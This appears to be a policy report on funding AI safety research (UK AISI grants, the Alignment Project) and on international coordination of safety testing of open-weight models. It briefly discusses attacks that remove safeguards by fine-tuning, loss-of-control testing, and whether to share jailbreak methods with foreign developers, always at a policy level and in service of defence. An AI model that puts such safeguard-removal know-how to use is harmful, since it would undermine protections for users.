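The Systemic Safety Grants came first and dealt with the effects of AI on society and essential services. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* describes an initial pot of £4 million that would grow to £8.5 million. The initial pot was enough for twenty grants at the £200,000 ceiling, so the scheme could have paid for all its projects without the planned increase. The awards AISI announced in April 2025 include a University of Leeds project on cooperation between AI agents in telecommunications, and another on models that work out where a photograph was taken. The projects were due to last 12 months.

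The Challenge Fund is a better match for open-weight models because it covers misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards. Universities and non-profits anywhere can apply, but companies can't, so a small open-weight developer would need an academic or non-profit partner. Applicants must propose research that would not happen without the grant. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, a decision should take about ten weeks at most, which is quick for public research money. The same page still advertises a webinar from June 2025 and doesn't say how many grants have been awarded. If the fund spent its full £5 million, it would pay for at least 25 projects.

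### The Alignment Project

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project with just over £15 million from several backers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment work in the previous year. Open Philanthropy was also Transformer's main funder. In February 2026, new partners brought the Alignment Project's total to £27 million, and UK AISI announced the first 60 grants.

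The backers give different things, and the announcements put a value on only a few of them:

| Partner | Known contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6 million in cash |
| Amazon Web Services | Up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Anthropic | Computing, amount not stated |
| Canada's institute, through CIFAR | Up to $1 million for Canadian research |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | Help in administering OpenAI's grant |
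| UK AISI | Funding, expert advice and the selection process |

CIFAR (2025) gives the Canadian sum. The other partners include Microsoft, Australia's institute, two British public research funders and several charities and investment funds, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Some investors also offer venture capital to projects that could become businesses. Without a figure for each partner, outsiders cannot tell how much of the £27 million is public money or whether it includes the value of Amazon's credits.

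UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out how applicants get a grant:

1. They submit a short proposal, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the results they expect to deliver and 200 on the budget.
2. Reviewers judge its relevance, feasibility, originality and practical use, and whether the team can do the work.
3. Successful applicants spend four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor, an expert whom the institute assigns to them.
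4. A panel independent of those sponsors assesses the full proposal.
5. Each funder may also score it by its own criteria before the final decision.

The independent panel in the fourth step matters because a sponsor who helped write a proposal will probably want it to succeed. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101, and funded 60, or about one in 13. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant would be £450,000.

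Some of the rules are hard on small groups. UK AISI's *How to apply* welcomes independent teams, but the application form asks for an organisation's legal registration number. This may exclude informal groups of volunteers, which NIST's consortium also excludes. The programme also pays monthly in arrears, after a grantee has reported on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. A university can cover salaries while it waits for the money, but a new non-profit may struggle to do so.

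Researchers also can't count on another funding round. In February the government promised one for the summer of 2026. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants.

### How much reaches open-weight research?

UK AISI has not broken its awards down by type of model, so the share that goes to open-weight safety is unknown. None of the three projects it describes in detail is specifically about open weights. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, and a Stanford team wants to make the results of training more predictable.

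The programme's scope suggests the share is small. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions and how to design systems that don't attempt them. A model that helps a criminal because someone has removed its safeguards is doing what its user wants, so research on that problem may not qualify. Many grantees probably use open-weight models in their experiments. This work may improve open-weight safety indirectly, but an institute should count it separately from research on problems that begin when a developer publishes the weights.

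The institute could ask applicants on the application form whether their project studies open-weight safeguards, altered copies or the effects of publication, and publish the total for each. It could then see whether it was neglecting open-weight safety before choosing topics for the next round.

### Computing, staff and other help in kind

Partners often give computing, data or staff time instead of money. For example, CoreWeave donated chips for *Deep Ignorance*, the study of training-data filters, and members of NIST's consortium offer expertise and facilities. Such gifts save money, but a small partner still needs funds to pay its own staff.

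A gift of computing also has to suit the research. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have promised £200 million in AI credits to Britain's new biosecurity laboratory, twice the government's £100 million, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. The credits are for the companies' own models, so a scientist might use them to analyse a virus with Claude but couldn't use them to fine-tune a copy of Kimi on rented chips. Amazon's cloud credits are more flexible because researchers can use them to run any downloaded model that fits on the machines. Credits also probably cost the giver less than their stated value, since a company normally charges customers more than it spends on computing.

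Charities can support work that neither a company nor a ministry wants to fund. They paid for part of the Alignment Project, and the larger private funds for online safety tools combine charitable and company money. But charities can change their priorities as quickly as governments can. A partner that relies on one donor, public or private, has no protection if that donor leaves.

### When a developer pays for research on its own products

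Developers have relevant knowledge and a good reason to pay for safety research, but they also gain or lose from the results. A company that sells closed models benefits from evidence that safeguards on open-weight models fail, while a company that publishes weights benefits from evidence that those safeguards work. Either can affect what the public learns, without interfering with an experiment, by funding the questions whose answers are likely to help its business.

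OpenAI provides about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the grant doesn't influence selection and only pays for more of the projects reviewers had already approved. The dates make this plausible, because UK AISI planned to decide in November 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. But OpenAI's assurance covers only one round, and the programme's rules let every funder score proposals by its own criteria, so another company could do so in a later round.

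Some of the programme's advisers have ties to AI companies or grant recipients. Transformer noted that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board. Another adviser is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind, and Bengio's own non-profit received a grant. AISI asks the advisers to guide the programme's direction, and separate reviewers assessed the proposals, so these ties don't show that anyone improperly influenced an award. But the application guidance contains no rule on when an adviser or reviewer must step aside.

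Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, dealt with his own conflict of interest by selling his stake in Anthropic after he joined. That was expensive, and few academics could do the same, since many depend on companies for research money or computing. A workable rule would require everyone who chooses projects to declare such ties and stay out of decisions about a company that pays them or about its competitors. Funders could recommend subjects but should not score proposals about their own or their rivals' models.

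The institute, or another body with no model to sell, should hold the money and pay the researchers. If a funder paid them directly each month, it could dispute the next milestone because it disliked an early result. The institute should pay for completed work whether the safeguard succeeds or fails. It could also publish each project's question and measurement method at the start, so outsiders would notice if the result never appeared.

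Funders may need to see a paper early to check for trade secrets or dangerous instructions, but an independent reviewer should decide what to remove. The same rule should apply to the institute, since UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with selected agencies and companies. A ministry can have as much reason as a company to want a particular result unpublished.

### A budget for one shared tool

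Suppose an institute spends a year building a public test of whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive fine-tuning, then maintains it for three years. Some of the prices in this hypothetical project are real.

The budget covers two engineers at £145,000 each, the most that UK AISI pays anyone below senior level. An assumed 30 per cent for pensions and other employment costs brings the total for staff to £377,000 in the first year. After that, a half-time post is enough to maintain the test.

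**Computing.** The team tests 20 models and attacks each in 25 ways. Each attack takes an assumed 120 chip-hours, for instance eight H100 chips running for 15 hours, so the total is 60,000 chip-hours. At $4 an hour for an H100, the price Maiwald and colleagues used in their protein study, the bill is $240,000, or about £180,000. That budget might be enough for models the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B, but a model as large as Kimi K3 would need far more. In each later year, the team tests ten new models.

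For **outside testing**, two independent groups each receive £50,000, the smallest Challenge Fund grant, to look for ways to cheat the test. One group repeats the work every year. The numbers of staff, models, attacks and groups are assumptions.

| Cost | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | £377,000 | £94,250 |
| Computing | £180,000 | £90,000 |
| Outside testing | £100,000 | £50,000 |
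| **Total** | **£657,000** | **£234,250** |

The first year would cost more than three times the maximum Challenge Fund grant but fit within the Alignment Project's £1 million limit. That cost equals about 1 per cent of UK AISI's yearly budget or 6 per cent of CAISI's. The three years of maintenance would cost another £702,750, slightly more than building the test. Even if the institute halved spending on computing and outside testing in those years, maintenance would still cost £492,750, three-quarters of the first year's cost.

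### Why grants leave out maintenance

Someone has to keep a safeguard test up to date with new models and fine-tuning methods, and check that developers haven't trained on its questions. If that work stops, companies may keep quoting a passing score after people have learned how to get past the safeguard. An abandoned test could then be worse than none, because it would reassure a hospital or bank without good reason.

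The usual grant rules reward work other than maintenance. The Alignment Project asks for ideas that go beyond incremental improvements, but most maintenance consists of small improvements. Its grants pay for agreed milestones and end with a final report, but maintenance has no natural end. The Systemic Safety Grants gave projects only 12 months, and it may take longer than that before a test proves outdated on a new model.

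A funder could require a maintenance plan before it awards the grant and hold back part of the money for later years. In the example, that would raise the project's cost to about £1.36 million, above the Alignment Project's normal limit. The funder would support fewer new projects, but more of them would remain useful. It could also release the reserve one year at a time and stop if nobody used the tool.

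Alternatively, the developers that use the test could pay for its upkeep. Five developers would each owe £46,850 a year, a small sum for a large company. But each could again wait for the others to pay, and a developer that disliked its score would have a reason to leave. The test would also be less independent if it relied on funding from the companies being tested.

An institute's regular budget is a better source because maintenance is a permanent job and the public shares the benefit. UK AISI has planned funding until March 2030. If work on the test began at the end of 2026, that funding would cover the first year and a little over two of the three years of maintenance, although the government could change its plans. CAISI would find it harder to promise maintenance, since a third of its 2026 money comes from a two-year loan. It could still build the test, but before work starts it should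 agree with a university or an open-source foundation on who will maintain the test and how that work will be funded.

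## Can institutes organise this work across borders?

A safety test that one government builds is useful in every country where people download the same models, so governments have good reason to share the work. Nine countries and the European Union already compare test methods through the International Network, and UK AISI has separate agreements with several foreign partners. But the Network doesn't include China, whose companies publish most of the leading open-weight models.

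A published model can pass through several countries before it harms anyone. A company in Beijing might put the weights on an American hosting site, a firm in Nairobi might fine-tune them, and a criminal elsewhere might use the altered copy against a British hospital. Each government has authority over at most one part of that chain. Even if the Network's members agreed on everything, they would have direct authority over only four of the eleven developers in Artificial Analysis' ranking of November 2026: three American companies and France's Mistral. Of the rest, six are Chinese and one is Emirati.

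### The International Network

Governments agreed to create the Network at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American institute chaired their first meeting, in San Francisco that November. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the members planned to do safety research, develop good practice for testing, find common ways to interpret the results, and share information with countries at every stage of development.

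The members also agreed that risk assessments should be reproducible, which is easier with open weights because every institute can keep the same file.

At the San Francisco meeting, governments and charities promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as images and audio made with AI. One aim was to find safeguards that stop models from producing sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. Open-weight image models especially need such safeguards because users can switch off an outside filter. The total includes only the first year of South Korea's four-year pledge of $7.2 million. USAID, the American foreign-aid agency, pledged a large part of the total, $3.8 million, but the government closed the agency in 2025.

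By February 2026 the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members. In December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and invited companies and other technical organisations. They discussed automated evaluations, in which software puts questions to a model and grades the answers. In February they published the practices they had agreed on and the questions they had not settled. They met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue this work. UK AISI reported on that meeting on 23 July, the same day it and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3.

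An agenda limited to measurement lets governments cooperate even if they disagree about regulation, but it leaves out the decisions that matter most for open-weight models, such as when a developer should withhold the weights.

American aims may limit the Network too. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part partly to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members need not share this aim, but a Chinese body would find it hard to join a group whose founder gives this reason for taking part.

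The Network had no secretariat when it started, so the American and British institutes did most of the organising. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a small secretariat with permanent places for those two institutes and temporary places for others. It also suggested a joint fund, partly so that members with little money could take part. CAISI's troubles in 2026 strengthen the case for a secretariat, because if the White House can stop CAISI from publishing its work, the Network needs staff elsewhere who can keep a shared project going. They also weaken the case for giving the American institute a permanent place.

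### What the joint tests involved

The Network's first joint test used an open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Shortly before the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested its general academic knowledge and its ability in several languages. They also looked for "closed-domain" hallucinations, which are false claims a model makes when it should be answering from a supplied text. NIST reported that small differences in method and in how the testers got the best performance out of the model could affect the results.

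NIST doesn't explain why the institutes chose Llama, but convenience is a plausible reason. All three could run identical weights without asking Meta for special access, and Meta couldn't change the model during the test. Sharing a closed model before release is much harder. Adan and colleagues advised against doing it across the whole Network because companies would worry about their secrets, and some members might have weaker computer security than others.

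Even when weights are free, members are not equally able to use them. At 16 bits each, Llama's 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least eleven chips with 80 gigabytes each. An institute without that hardware needs a partner to run the model for it.

Suppose two institutes send the same 200 harmful requests to the same downloaded model. The model refuses 90 per cent of them in one institute's test and 82 per cent in the other's. If the model's answers vary at random and independently, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points. The institutes therefore have reason to suspect that a difference in their methods caused the 8-point gap.

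When two institutes find different refusal rates for the same open-weight model, they first exchange their saved answers and grade them again. If they now give the same answers the same score, one of them had probably counted vague replies as refusals. If they still find more refusals in one set of answers than in the other, they compare the model's settings and the wording of the requests, then both repeat the test with the same configuration. They can do this with open weights because both know that the model hasn't changed.

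Language makes the comparison harder. A request translated from English into Swahili may become vaguer or more alarming, so a different refusal rate could come from the translation. Native speakers would need to check the requests as well as the answers. Kenya's institute could contribute more to this work than its share of the world's computing power suggests. A small firm that adapts an open-weight model for local customers may be the first to offer it widely in a language the developer never tested.

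In July 2025 UK AISI reported on another joint exercise, this time with AI agents, that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. With agents, testers also have to agree on which tools the model may use, how long it may work, and whether a half-finished attack counts as a success. These choices matter for open weights because each company that downloads a model may connect it to different tools. A joint result is useful to such a company only if the testers describe the whole system, including the tools.

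### Agreements between two countries

Two institutes can often agree faster than ten. In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models. On 25 May 2026, UK AISI announced an agreement with Australia's institute to work together on good practice in evaluation and share research findings. The UK and Germany issued a joint statement on the safety of advanced AI on 30 June. Germany takes part in the Network only through the European Union, so the statement gives Britain a direct German partner.

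The Australian and German texts, as UK AISI summarises them, are broad enough to cover open-weight models, although neither singles them out. Because anyone can download these models, the two sides wouldn't need to negotiate access and could focus on dividing the work, with one institute testing the original model and the other testing popular altered copies.

Pairs of countries can also handle secrets more easily. Adan and colleagues thought that methods for testing national-security risks might be best kept among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence. Britain and Australia do, but neither has the same relationship with Kenya or Singapore. Separate deals are a clumsy way to cover everyone, however. Ten members would need 45 agreements to link every pair, and a model's developer might receive slightly different questions under each. A common template would avoid much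 of that.

### The Paris Call

The widest political agreement of 2026 came on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many by video. They discussed a declaration called the Paris Call for AI safety and security. According to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026), Macron summed up its priorities as better independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, faster sharing of warnings about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers.

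Six countries signed the Call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which draws on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profit organisations also signed, including Bengio's LawZero. The Call remains open to others.

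The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, but their countries were not among the first signatories. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also attended, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. No Chinese developer is on A Haber's list either. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan found no official EU representative among the participants, even though the EU's AI Office is the only member of the Network that can order a model off the market.

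ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework for assessing advanced models, which governments, developers and researchers would build on the Network's work. The tests would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. The signatories also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, collect them in a public repository, strengthen early warnings and consider a dedicated international mechanism for cooperation.

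The repository could help users of open-weight models a great deal. A hospital in Norway that had downloaded a model could look it up and see what testers in several countries had found. But each entry would have to identify the exact version of the weights, including any fine-tuning. The repository would also need entries for Chinese models, and the institutes can supply these without the developers signing anything.

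Other promises are harder to apply to open weights. Developers agree to provide ways to interrupt their systems, which Mistral can do on its own service but not for downloaded copies. Mistral will also depend on users and hosting companies to report serious incidents involving those copies. Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. For open weights, they will have to divide that liability among the original developer, whoever altered the model, and the company that put it into a product. Neither ABC Color nor BetaKit reports a separate rule for open weights.

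Hugging Face's signature may therefore be more valuable than it looks, because the company can require better documentation or remove a dangerous file even when the model's developer never signed the Call. But nobody can force it to keep the promise. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué sets no timetable and describes no sanctions.

The governments also want different things from the process. Macron told the newspaper Les Echos that France would promote European regulation and press the Americans, Canadians and others to follow. The American institute, by contrast, has a duty to guard against burdensome foreign rules. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange on risk assessment but said that countries could monitor models in different ways. Her position is probably the easiest for an institute to work with, since two countries can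 use the same test and respond differently to the result.

An earlier summit in Paris dealt with open models more directly, but mainly as a benefit. Its declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (Canada's Prime Minister's Office, 2025), presents open models as part of the solution to unequal access to AI and describes a new platform for public-interest AI that will support openness, audits and computing. China signed, according to the copy published by France's Gendarmerie nationale, while the United States and Britain declined. A proposal on open-weight safety may have a better chance with China and poorer countries if it starts from this interest in access.

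### Reaching Chinese developers

Foreign governments have met Chinese officials about AI safety several times. China attended the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, and Chinese and American officials held talks in Geneva. Academics and former officials from the two countries have also met informally. In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios.

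The incident channel could be useful if a Chinese open-weight model turned out to have a dangerous ability that nobody had noticed. But officials on both sides would still need engineers who could understand the warning and reach the developer. An institute can supply those engineers on one side, but it is less clear who would do so in China, which had no official national institute in late 2024.

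Adan and colleagues named several Chinese bodies that did similar work. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab built a widely used testing platform called OpenCompass and a benchmark that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a ministry think tank, runs its own model tests. University centres such as Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance have more experience of policy and of meeting foreign experts.

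CAICT probably has the best access to regulators and companies, but foreign governments would worry most about what it passed on to the Chinese state. A university centre seems less threatening but may have little influence over Moonshot or DeepSeek. The Shanghai lab looks like a reasonable compromise for technical work, although it also develops AI and so has its own interests.

China could join some of the Network's activities without becoming a full member. Adan and colleagues suggested associate status for the Chinese government, without voting rights, or observer status for particular institutions and scientists. The Bletchley summit set a precedent when its British hosts invited Chinese officials to some sessions but not others. A working group with one task and a fixed end date would be the safest place to begin, since the members could choose not to renew it if the cooperation went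 badly. Singapore might be a better host than the United States. Singapore's institute helped run the first joint test, and the country has no official policy of treating Chinese AI companies as adversaries.

### Who should write the standards?

Shared tests have more influence when they become standards, which are agreed descriptions of how to do something. Standards are usually voluntary, but a government can make one binding by referring to it in law. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) compares three groups in which institutes could help write standards, and rates each on how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work, and how much technical expertise it would have.

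| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with those allies | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through the established standards bodies | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

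The allies could move fastest on the test that open-weight models most need, a worst-case test before release like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. They already have institutes with the right skills, though Fort notes that most would need a broader mandate and more staff to write standards. Chinese developers could ignore the resulting standard, but Fort hopes that a good one would spread anyway, much as companies outside Europe sometimes adopt European rules. Open-weight standards could spread through customers and hosts. If large cloud companies asked for the test before offering a model, a Chinese developer that wanted foreign business would have a reason to run it, but the cloud companies' requirement would not affect a criminal who downloads the weights from another site.

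An agreement between the United States and China suits emergencies better. Published weights can't be recalled like a faulty product, but the two countries could agree on how quickly to warn each other, which hosts to contact, and what technical details defenders need. Fort thinks such talks would probably be private, without companies or civil society. That would be a poor way to write detailed rules for open models, because it would exclude Mistral, Hugging Face and the many people who adapt models. American officials also suspect China of trying to manipulate international standards bodies, though Fort argues that a smaller forum might reduce this worry.

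The global route is a joint committee of two private standards organisations, ISO and IEC. In August 2024 it had 39 participating members and 26 observers. Each country sends one national standards body, so an institute would usually advise that body. Fort thinks this advice could reduce industry's influence on committee members who lack deep knowledge of AI.

The committee is too slow to define a dangerous capability. ISO typically revises a standard every five years, while Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.4 in less than six months. ISO also charges for most of its standards, which would annoy the volunteers who adapt open models. But the committee would be a good place to agree on something that changes slowly, such as a label that records which model a copy descends from, what has changed, and which tests the new version has passed. Such a label is useful only if developers and hosts everywhere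 can read it.

Fort treats the three groups as complementary. Allied institutes could write and try out a test, then submit it to the global committee once the method was stable. Chinese developers might distrust a finished text that arrived this way, so letting their engineers comment on a draft first would help.

### What to share with a rival

One argument against working with Chinese bodies is that it could help a competitor. Adan and colleagues point out that institutes may not want to share techniques for getting better performance out of a model, because others could use them to build more powerful systems. Institutes may also want to hide details of a model's design, but this concern largely disappears with open weights, since anyone can already inspect the design.

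Sharing methods for removing safeguards is riskier when a model's weights are open. The developer of a closed model can usually block a newly revealed method within days, but the same method will keep working on every downloaded copy of an open-weight model. Giving it to a foreign laboratory increases the number of people who could leak or misuse it, and nobody can repair the damage afterwards. Companies may also stop giving an institute access to their closed models if they think it passes methods or results to a rival country.

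The argument for including Chinese developers is that only they can change their models' weights before release. If an institute shares its findings only with allies, it protects its methods but leaves the model as dangerous as before. Withholding a finding is a mistake when it is simple and the developer could easily fix the fault, but may be justified when the explanation would teach the developer how to build a weapon or break into a network.

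The choice therefore depends on what the institute would share. The table gives one reasonable way to separate what to share with a Chinese developer from what to withhold.

| Material | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of a serious incident | Yes | Both sides need to recognise the same emergency |
| General test software | Yes | Tools such as Inspect are already public |
| Safeguard failures in the developer's own model | Yes, privately before release | The developer can still correct the weights |
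| Advice on why its model failed at hacking tasks | No | The advice could make the model more dangerous |
| Instructions for fine-tuning a model for harm | No | They would work on copies already in use |
| Secret questions about weapons | No | Even some allies should not receive them |

The third row is the hardest to apply. To fix a fault, a developer has to know roughly what went wrong, but a detailed example could be dangerous. An institute could start by sharing the type of request that got through and the share of attempts that succeeded. If the developer couldn't reproduce the problem, the institute could supply a harmless example that exploits the same weakness. It should also ask the developer to agree beforehand to report whether the fix worked.

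Some developers will refuse, and others may use the warning only to hide the fault from the next tester. The institute can limit the second risk by withholding some test questions and running them on the published weights. It can then tell the public whether the safeguards improved, without revealing the questions.

For such an exchange, an institute needs a contact at the company before the model appears. Under Moonshot's schedule for Kimi K3, outsiders had eleven days to test the hosted version and report a fault before the weights were due. An institute might have managed this if it already had an engineer's address and an agreed way to send confidential results, but almost certainly not if it first had to ask its foreign ministry for an introduction.
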